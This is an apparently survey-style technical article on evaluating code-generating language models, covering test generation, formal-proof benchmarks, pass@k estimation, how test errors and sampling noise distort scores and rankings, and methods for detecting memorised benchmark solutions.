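AutoCode generates three kinds of test: every small input where feasible, random and extreme inputs that cause errors such as number overflow, and inputs that make inefficient programs run as slowly as possible. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 model-written programs for each, the full system accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. Leaving out any one kind of test raised the share of wrong programs accepted to between 1.4% and 1.7%, so the three kinds catch many of the same errors.

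### Tests aimed at a particular program

The generators described so far never see the program under test. CodeHacker, which also repairs checkers, instead writes tests to break one specific program. A language model reads the program, guesses its weakness, and checks the guess by running the program on small inputs or by calculating, for instance, whether a number will overflow. It then writes an input that should trigger the fault, or a generator if the input is large. The attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

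Shi and colleagues chose target programs that had passed the available tests but failed the official ones, so every target had a known fault. The best attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of them, but only 23.8% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Because even the best attacker missed about a third of the faulty programs, a program that survives such an attack may still be wrong.

In the Codeforces hacks that gave CodeHacker its name, human contestants attack programs that have already passed the site's first tests, and they lose points if they fail. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected 393,382 successful attacks. They had to drop 104,765 of them because Codeforces had shortened the inputs, which left 288,617 attacks on 5,578 problems. The dataset includes the code of only 2,196 of the broken programs, so for most attacks nobody can use it to study the fault itself. About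 15% of all attempts used an invalid input, which suggests that people also find the rules hard to follow. (Hort and Moonen call a wrong program that passes a "false negative", the reverse of the usual term.)

Zhou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each compared their tests with four earlier sets, including HardTests, another collection written with language models. Zhou and colleagues used 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions each, half of them correct. The figures below from Shi and colleagues cover only C++ submissions to 1,000 problems that need no special checker. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that they reject.

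| Test set | AutoCode evaluation: wrong accepted | AutoCode evaluation: correct rejected | CodeHacker evaluation: wrong accepted | CodeHacker evaluation: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
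| CodeHacker | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

CodeContests shows almost opposite faults in the two evaluations. Much of the difference probably comes from invalid inputs, which Shi and colleagues removed from every test set before measuring. Invalid inputs make both correct and wrong programs fail, so a test set full of them can seem good at catching errors. The missing checkers in CodeContests would have the same effect, which Shi and colleagues avoided by choosing problems that don't need a checker. A low false-acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of a good test set unless the false-rejection rate is also low.

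Each team's own tests accepted the fewest wrong programs in its evaluation. Shi and colleagues had an advantage because, unlike the other test sets, their new tests were written to catch wrong programs that had passed CodeContests+.

Their tests changed current models' scores much less than HumanEval+ had changed GPT-4's. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5-Mini to 0.2 points behind, differences too small to show which is better.

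### How many tests are enough

More tests help only if they catch different errors. When Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ from 764 tests per task to about 16, GPT-4's score rose only from 76.2% to 78.0%. The most useful selection method was to keep tests that had caught wrong programs from other models, which on its own gave GPT-4 a score of 78.7%. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution gave it 86.0%, close to its score on the original HumanEval, because running a line of code often doesn't expose a mistake in it.

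Luo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch a known collection of wrong programs. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and enter 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Here is their small example:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
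| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The limit is the table's rank, the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the rank is 3, and tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough. Any program that passes tests 1 and 2 has a 0 in both columns, so it also has a 0 for test 3.

The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed; in this example, tests 3 and 4 alone would catch all four programs. Luo and colleagues found that the rank was below 20 for most of the contest problems they examined and close to 30 for some. The calculation covers only the wrong programs already in the table, so a new program with a new mistake could pass all the chosen tests.

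They also used the table to select 9,347 wrong programs with varied faults, across 877 problems. The best test-generation method they tried caught 63% of them. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of the selected ones, because the full collection contains many copies of the same easy mistakes. So a true negative rate depends heavily on which wrong programs the researchers use.

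Official contest tests, which most of these studies treat as definitive, also miss some wrong programs. Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 C++ programs that had passed the official tests for 106 AtCoder problems. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and it wrote up to 50 tests per problem. Those tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and four other agents brought the total to 906 (4.4%). Human reviewers checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. The programs were the first 200 accepted for each problem, so the percentage may not hold for all of AtCoder.

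The official tests in turn caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's tests missed. On programs with known logic errors, the official tests caught 93.6%, the five agents between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random tests in the same number about 83%. (The official figure is below 100% mainly because the comparison leaves out timeouts.)

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues measured what each additional test added. A single random input did better than a single input from the agent, but the random inputs soon stopped revealing new errors. Towards the end, each extra input from the agent added nearly six times as much coverage as an extra random one. A benchmark builder who looked at only the first few tests could conclude too early that no errors were left.

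### Proofs instead of tests

Some benchmarks require the model to prove that its program is correct. These benchmarks need a specification, which states precisely which outputs are correct for each allowed input. The model writes the program and any proof steps needed, and a tool such as Lean, Dafny or Verus checks that the program meets the specification.

For the toy task, the specification would require the output to equal the sum of the even numbers from 1 to n, for every positive integer n. The formula program satisfies it. If the first k even numbers add up to k(k + 1), then adding the next one, 2(k + 1), gives (k + 1)(k + 2), which is the same formula for k + 1. No valid proof exists for the rounding program, which is wrong at n = 3, or for the lookup program. A checked proof therefore rules out brittle solutions like these.

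Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 ready-made specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Newer models do much better. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three coding agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 HumanEval tasks adapted for Lean. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the tasks whose reference specification was sound.

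The remaining risk is that the specification is wrong. If the toy specification said only that the output must be even, a program that always printed 0 could be proved correct. If it said "below n" instead of "up to n", the correct program would fail and a wrong one would pass. Checking that a specification is well formed catches neither mistake because, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out, a well-formed statement can still express the wrong relation.

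Such errors are common. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 more tasks, the description had two defensible readings. CLEVER also asks the model to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that appeared valid for 159 tasks. Over several attempts, it could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference, so the benchmark was rejecting reasonable answers, much as a faulty test would.

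A failed proof can sometimes reveal an error in the specification. *KVerus* (2026), which presents a tool that writes proofs for Rust programs, describes repeated failures to prove that one step in a memory-management system was safe. The specification had left out two necessary conditions. One was that the step must never apply to the root of a tree, because the root has no parent to look up.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 500 bug reports and requests from real software projects. About a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still failed on some input that the specification covered. Given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0%. Some of that gain may come from information about the hidden tests, because the system that wrote the specifications could see them and adjusted the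 specifications to match. When the model had to write its own specifications, its results did not improve, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

Even in SWE-Proof, the guarantee depends partly on tests. The proof assumes facts about the project's existing functions, which Ma and colleagues check by running those functions on many inputs. For two of the three proof tools, they also have to compare a Python translation of the verified program with the project's real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. They consider that translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

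*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) addresses incomplete specifications by scoring together, on 400 tasks, whether the specification covers the stated requirements and whether the program satisfies it. Other benchmarks combine proofs with execution. *AxDafny* (2026) translates its verified programs into Python and runs them on contest tests under fixed time limits, because a proof that the output is right does not show that the program is fast enough. A proof also does not show how the model found the program. CLEVER's tasks come from HumanEval, so a model could write a correct proof for a memorised solution.

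## How verdicts become a score, and how errors distort it

When a model writes one program per task, its score is the share of tasks it passes. Researchers often sample many programs per task instead, to reduce the effect of luck or to measure how much extra attempts help.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@k is to sample k programs for each task and count the tasks on which at least one passes. Kulal and colleagues did this, but the result can vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead sample n programs per task, where n is at least k, and count the c programs that pass. They then calculate

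pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k programs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The chance that a random group contains no passing program is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five programs, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

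The shortcut of calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)<sup>k</sup> from the pass rate, c/n, gives a result that is too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.832. The formula is equivalent to drawing programs with replacement, so the same failure can use up two attempts.

A smaller case shows the bias exactly. If each program has a 50% chance of passing, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With n = 2, the number of passes is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in those cases, for a weighted average of 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.625.

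The formula removes the bias but not the noise. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends that n be at least two to four times k.

The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pooling the tasks' pass rates before computing pass@k generally gives a different answer. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its pass@10 is 50%, but computing it from the pooled pass rate of 50% would give 99.9%. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, that rate would give 96% after ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved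 44 of the 128 problems.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the further mistake of using n for the number of tests run on a single program. A program that passed 3 of 10 tests would then get a pass@5 of 0.917, even though it failed the task.

Even a correctly calculated pass@k can be far higher than the success rate a user would get, because it counts a task as solved if any of the k programs passes, and the user may not know which one that is. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, passed 77.5% of HumanEval tasks at least once in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues submitted only one program per task, the one with the highest average probability per token (roughly, per word), Codex-S passed 44.5%.

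### When some verdicts are wrong

The formula counts programs that pass, not programs that are correct. A simple model of the difference needs three numbers: the share s of programs that are correct, the chance f that a wrong program passes, and the chance r that a correct program fails. The observed pass rate is then

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

Suppose 60% of programs are correct (s = 0.60), and the tests accept 20% of wrong programs (f = 0.20) and reject 5% of correct ones (r = 0.05). Correct programs then contribute 0.57 to the pass rate and wrong ones 0.08, for a total of 0.65. About 12% of the accepted programs are wrong (0.08 / 0.65).

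Papers may call either the 20% or the 12% the "false positive rate". The 20% stays the same in every row below, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong changes with the model:

| Programs that are correct | Observed pass rate | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 65% |
| 60% | 65% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 2% |

In the third row, the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out, so the score is correct even though some of the verdicts are wrong. The same tests understate the ability of stronger models.

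The share of wrong programs that pass (f) and the share of passing programs that are wrong can move in opposite directions. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the larger HumanEval+ test set to decide which programs were correct. On the original tests, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. But a strong model also makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its passing programs can be wrong. With no false rejections, a model that is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5% would have 12% wrong programs among its passes, while one that is right 85% of the time and has an f of 31% would have 5%.

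### What repeated attempts do to false acceptances

If a model never solves a task, its pass@10 on that task should be zero. But if the tests have an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, so the model's pass@10 would be about 89%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt faces the same 20% risk, which is rarely true across a whole benchmark. If the tests for one task in five accepted every wrong program and the rest accepted none, the average risk would still be 20%, but a model that solved nothing would score 20% whether it made one attempt per task or ten. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases because some tasks have much weaker tests than others. Attempts also stop being independent if the model revises its program to pass the tests it failed.

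The HumanEval+ results from Liu and colleagues show that allowing more attempts can widen or narrow the error. For Vicuna-7B, the original tests overstated pass@1 by only 0.6 percentage points relative to the larger test set (10.9% against 10.3%), but overstated pass@100 by 7.3 points. For ChatGPT, the gap shrank from 6.9 points at pass@1 to 2.9 at pass@100. A strong model given 100 attempts usually writes at least one correct program, so wrong programs that also pass don't change the score.

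### Resampling until a program passes

False acceptances do more harm when a system submits the first program that passes, because it may stop at a wrong one before reaching a correct one. In the example with s = 0.60, an accepted program is correct 88% of the time (0.57 / 0.65). One attempt produces a correct submission 57% of the time, and a second raises this to 77%. More attempts cannot raise it above 88%, so a model that is right 90% of the time on its first try will always do better.

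Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, accepted or rejected them with the original tests, and checked the accepted programs for correctness with HumanEval+. They repeated the experiment on MBPP with 50 programs per task.

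The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong.

Iyengar presents the rise from 1.5% to 31% as a replication of this study. But those percentages are the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues plotted how many passing programs are correct. Both results can be true, but they would seem to conflict if a reader assumed the two "false positive rates" were the same quantity.

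Stroebl and colleagues also penalised wrong submissions. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and submitting nothing earned zero. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, even though generating attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best choice was to make no attempts.

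Programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, because easy tasks tend to be accepted earlier. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, about 16% of accepted programs are wrong. If the tests reject that attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and 42% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are wrong. With further rejections, the share of accepted programs that are wrong approaches 63%.

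The study depends on HumanEval+ judging programs correctly. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the true ceilings would be lower if it accepted any wrong programs. They would be higher if it rejected correct ones. The team found errors of this second kind and dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which the larger test set rejected every program that had passed the original tests, mainly because its comparison code failed on large numbers. They didn't examine contamination, which could help some models pass the original tests.

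Iyengar's later method takes this ceiling as given and chooses which models to sample and how often. It bases these choices on a test suite's measured errors on a small set of programs whose correctness is known. On CodeContests, when programs were accepted based on the public tests, its choices came within 0.62 percentage points of the best possible in hindsight. Always using the strongest model came within 0.94 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

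Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that results from a few attempts generally cannot predict results from many. They confirmed this on mathematics problems, not code. A success rate that climbs quickly over the first few attempts may therefore level off soon after.

### Sampling error with 164 or 500 tasks

Even with perfect tests, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. If they are a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks and the model writes one program for each, the standard error of a score p on N tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. N is 164 for HumanEval, 500 for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, and 2,294 for the full SWE-bench test set.

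| Score | 164 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,294 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±7.7 points | ±4.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 75% | ±6.6 points | ±3.8 points | ±1.8 points |
| 90% | ±4.6 points | ±2.6 points | ±1.2 points |

Sampling more programs per task reduces the part of this error that comes from random variation in the model's answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of tasks. Adding more programs or tasks would not correct a bias in the tests.

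When two models attempt the same tasks, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their margins. It considers only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied a paired test to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified. These entries are agents, systems in which a model can take many steps, such as reading files and running code. Neighbouring agents typically differed on 61 tasks, with one ahead by a single task overall. With 61 differing tasks, a significant lead would need to be at least 17 tasks, a split of 39 to 22. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs showed a significant difference.

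On the full SWE-bench test set, the same method could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. That set has more tasks, but its entries' scores are also much further apart, ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%.

### When test errors change a ranking

If f and r are the same for every model, test errors cannot change the expected order of the models. The observed pass rate is f + s(1 − f − r), so with f = 0.20 and r = 0.05 every gap between models shrinks to three-quarters of its true size, which makes it harder to tell from chance.

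If the tests' error rates differ between models, the models' ranking can change. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and 20% of its wrong solutions pass (f = 0.20), while model B is right 62% of the time and 10% of its wrong solutions pass (f = 0.10). If the tests reject 5% of correct solutions from both models (r = 0.05), A passes 65% of the time and B about 63%, so the worse model ranks first.

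It is hard to tell such a reversal from chance. When each model wrote one program per task, Phind-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that weak tests can misrank models. But their own results from repeated random sampling show no reversal, because Phind-CodeLlama led on both test sets, by 71.6% to 69.4% and by 67.0% to 62.5%. (That comparison slightly favours Phind-CodeLlama, which got the best of four sampling settings, while ChatGPT had only one.)

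Stronger tests have also reordered the SWE-bench leaderboards. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and repaired the code that reads the test results, which changed 11 of 45 ranks on SWE-bench Verified. The top two agents fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. The tougher tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected about 20% of the patches (proposed code changes) that had passed, and the leading agent, TRAE, fell to fifth.

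*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tested whether such changes were more than noise. In the SWE-ABS verdicts for the top thirty agents, the share of passing patches rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, a wider spread than chance would explain. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. The new order of close neighbours was therefore no more trustworthy than the old one.

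The corrections did help to separate agents that were further apart. Before the corrections, Dong and colleagues could not distinguish 23 of the 30 agents from the leader. Afterwards, the leading group contained only five agents.

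## Memorised solutions and how they are detected

One model may derive the formula for the toy task (print the sum of the even numbers up to n) while another reproduces it from a web page in its training data. Both submit the same program, so the harness gives them the same verdict. Evidence of memorisation has to come from outside the harness, such as the training data, the date of the task or the model's behaviour on other prompts.

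A model can draw on its training data more or less closely. In verbatim recall, it reproduces a solution almost word for word. It can also recall a near copy, such as the same task in different words or a solution in another programming language, and adapt it. More loosely still, it can rely on familiarity with a type of task. A model trained on hundreds of exercises about adding up sequences will probably solve the toy task even if it never saw that task or a copy of it.

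Familiarity with a type of task is ordinary learning and helps a model with new tasks of that type, whereas verbatim recall of a solution helps only with the task it solves. The line between a near copy of a task and another task of the same type is unclear. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a mathematics problem in a training set that differed from a test problem in little more than its names and numbers, but they left open whether that counts as contamination.

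### How tasks reach the training data

Benchmark solutions reach training data most directly through public repositories that hold the benchmark itself or someone's solutions to it. They can also come from contest sites, which keep old problems online and where many users publish their solutions. LiveCodeBench collected about 2,000 correct human solutions to LeetCode problems for one part of the benchmark, and anyone assembling training data could do the same. Tutorials are another source, because they explain standard exercises that benchmark writers also tend to choose.

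Benchmark tasks can also enter training data less obviously, through synthetic exercises. Developers often train one model on exercises that another model wrote, and if the model that wrote them was trained on a benchmark, some of the exercises may be versions of the benchmark's tasks. Yang and colleagues found reworded copies of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. They also found reworded copies of 31 tasks in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code, and of 14 in a sample of the GitHub code in RedPajama, another training set. The full collections may contain more.

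GPT-4 classified which exercises were reworded copies, and some of its matches are exercises that two people could easily have written independently. One is to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. Training on that exercise helps with the HumanEval task, but the same exercise would appear in many other places in a model's training data.

### Searching for copies

An overlap search looks for runs of words or characters that a benchmark task shares with the training data. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, and it reported that 25% of HumanEval had contaminated GPT-4's training data. A long match is good evidence that the text was in the training set, but it doesn't show that the model memorised it. If the match covers only the question, the solution may not have been in the training set.

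Overlap searches produce false alarms on short texts. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a search for overlap between a training set and a benchmark for finding code in a business-software language. In one part of the benchmark, the search flagged 23% of the items, although no complete pair of question and code matched. All 46 exact matches between questions were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array".

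*BenchChecker* (2026), a tool for auditing bug-fixing benchmarks, starts with a broader check of whether the training set includes the repository a task came from. On RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, models reproduced the exact missing code up to 60% more often when the repository was in their training set. Some of that difference may have another cause, since the repositories in a training set could also be more conventional and their code easier to predict.

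Overlap searches also miss reworded copies. To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues disguised HumanEval in two ways. They used a language model to rewrite the Python solutions with different names, styles and methods, repeating the rewrite if an overlap check still found a match. They also translated the tasks into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open code model, on the disguised versions and tested the models on the original HumanEval.

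| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B, pass@1 | CodeLlama 13B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Reworded Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| The original test items | 100% | 100% |

Training on a disguised copy of the test was enough for a small model to beat GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, which scored 67.0%. Even the C translations added about 12 points, although the test required Python. But training directly on a whole benchmark is an extreme case. In ordinary training, a reworded task may appear once among billions of other texts, so these figures show how large the effect can be but don't measure how much it has inflated any published score.

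Yang and colleagues then compared ways of finding the copies. One alternative to an overlap search is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This requires a similarity threshold, which misses copies if it is too strict and flags unrelated tasks if it is too loose. In their own method, the team used embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether each pair was the same task.

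The comparison used 200 pairs of programs, half copies and half random. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are copies with the share of copies that were flagged. The score ranges from 0, when a method finds no copies, to 1, when it flags every copy and nothing else.

| Method | Exact copies | Reworded Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
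|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words in a row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from a general text model | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros in the top row are expected, because the rewriting was designed to get past an overlap check. The near-perfect scores in the bottom row may be too high. Copies are easy to tell from random pairs, but a real training set contains many different exercises on the same topic, which are harder to tell apart from copies.

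All of these searches require the training data, which most developers of leading models do not publish. Even with the data, tracing a reworded item to its source can be hard. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found this in *Test of Time*, using 40 scientific papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model. For each paper, they made a fill-in-the-blank question from the wording of the abstract and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write a new question. They then used an influence function, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if a given training document had been given slightly more weight in training.

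The source paper ranked first among 10,000 training documents for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the new ones. The experiment can't show whether the model was using the paper in a way that the method could not detect or not using it at all. It also involved science questions, not code.

### Comparing scores by date

A model cannot have memorised a task that was first published after its training data cutoff. If it does much better on tasks from before the cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. This comparison requires reliable dates for the tasks and the cutoff, but not access to the training data.

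LiveCodeBench, which was built for this purpose, records the contest date of every problem so that users can score a model on any period. If a developer hasn't published a model's training cutoff, LiveCodeBench uses the model's release date. The May 2024 version had 511 problems: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Automatic filters remove problems with images and try to remove those with several right answers. The sites' own difficulty ratings help to exclude problems too hard for any model of the time. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote programs to generate test inputs for the LeetCode problems.

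DeepSeek-Base-33B, an open code model, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month that LiveCodeBench gives for the DeepSeek models' release. Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so a monthly score could easily be off by 20 points, but chance would not explain a fall from 60% to nearly zero. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems also fell after its stated cutoff.

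A smaller drop is harder to interpret. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The benchmark was adding about 40 problems a month, so the later group had perhaps 150. With that many problems, the later score alone would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Are newer tasks simply harder?

A score can also drop because the newer tasks are harder. One way to test this is to give the same tasks to a model that cannot have memorised them. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before LiveCodeBench's first problem, and its scores did not change drastically from month to month. This suggests the problems stayed about equally hard, which makes memorisation the better explanation for DeepSeek's sharp drop.

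Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady for all models, including those whose LeetCode scores fell. Together with GPT-4-Turbo's results, this suggests that the affected models had trained on LeetCode problems in particular, though the AtCoder scores alone would not rule out a rise in LeetCode's difficulty. The evidence for Claude 3 is unclear because the 2025 LiveCodeBench paper lists it among the models whose scores fell, gives two different dates for the drop, and elsewhere reports no significant change.

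In another case, difficulty explained a drop in accuracy better than memorisation did. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) examined TestEval, a benchmark in which models write test cases for LeetCode programs. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on programs from after its October 2023 cutoff was 0.89 times its accuracy on earlier ones. But accuracy fell by a similar proportion for three models whose training data extended past the end of the benchmark. The newer programs also had longer execution paths, averaging 289 statements compared with 220 for the older ones.

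Scores can also be compared across programming languages. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's pass@1 in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed low and steady. If the later tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages. However, a score that is already low has less room to fall, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between models with different cutoffs.

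Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 so that the same algorithm would still solve each one. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. If newer problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained, so the result suggests that the models had been relying on the original wording. But the rewriting may also have changed how hard the problems were to understand, and by different amounts for old and new ones.

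By contrast, Yang and colleagues' models gained a lot from reworded copies, probably because of a difference in the amount of exposure. Those models were trained intensively on the copies, while GPT-4 may have been trained on each contest problem only a few times, which could be enough to help with the original text but not with a new version.

A steady score across the cutoff does not rule out contamination either. Zhang and colleagues also tested eight models on 1,643 questions that o4-mini had written from mathematics and physics papers. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers dated after their cutoffs, perhaps because those questions were easier. Such a change in difficulty could hide an effect of memorisation. Using only problems from after the cutoff also does not exclude near copies, since a new contest problem can closely resemble an old one.

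### LiveCodeBench in late 2026

Tasks with release dates help detect memorisation only if new ones keep being added. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 was version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. If a model's training data runs past April 2025, that set contains no problems from after its training cutoff, so its scores on earlier and later problems can't be compared.

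Scores are also near the ceiling. Vals AI, an independent testing company, has stopped running LiveCodeBench on new releases because performance has saturated. On its final list, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.5%, and the top ten models are within three points of each other. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Vals AI gives what appears to be the same model 86.4%. That 5.3-point difference is larger than the gap between first and twentieth place on Vals AI's list. At this level, a score can depend more on the problems and harness used than on the model.

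Several newer benchmarks take the same approach. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) draws problems from Codeforces and international student contests, and keeps adding new ones. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected all 3,822 problems then on LeetCode but tested models on only 100 recent ones, because the older ones may be in the training data. Using so few problems makes the results less precise, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

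Other researchers use old problems and interpret the scores more cautiously. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CodeContests, which is older than both models' training cutoffs, and describes the results as a measure of retrieval and reasoning combined. Failures in such a test are easier to interpret than successes, because they show that anything the model remembered about the problem was not enough to solve it.

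### Asking the model to reproduce a task

In a completion test, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a benchmark task and checks whether it continues with the exact original text. The test doesn't require access to the training data, but Yang and colleagues point out that neither a match nor a mismatch is conclusive. Some text is easy to guess. A model given "return the sum of the even numbers up to" will probably continue with "n" whether or not it has seen the task. Reproducing an odd variable name or a spelling mistake from the original would be much better evidence of memorisation. A model that trained on a reworded copy may fail to complete the original text but still have memorised the solution.

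A related method measures how well the model predicts the whole text. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, applied it to 403 problems from programming olympiads held between 2023 and 2025. For each problem, they calculated the average probability that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, gave to each successive token of the task and of the official solution. If the model had memorised some of the problems, it should give their text higher probabilities and score higher on them. The correlation between probability and score was −0.02 for the tasks and −0.08 for the solutions, neither significantly different from zero.

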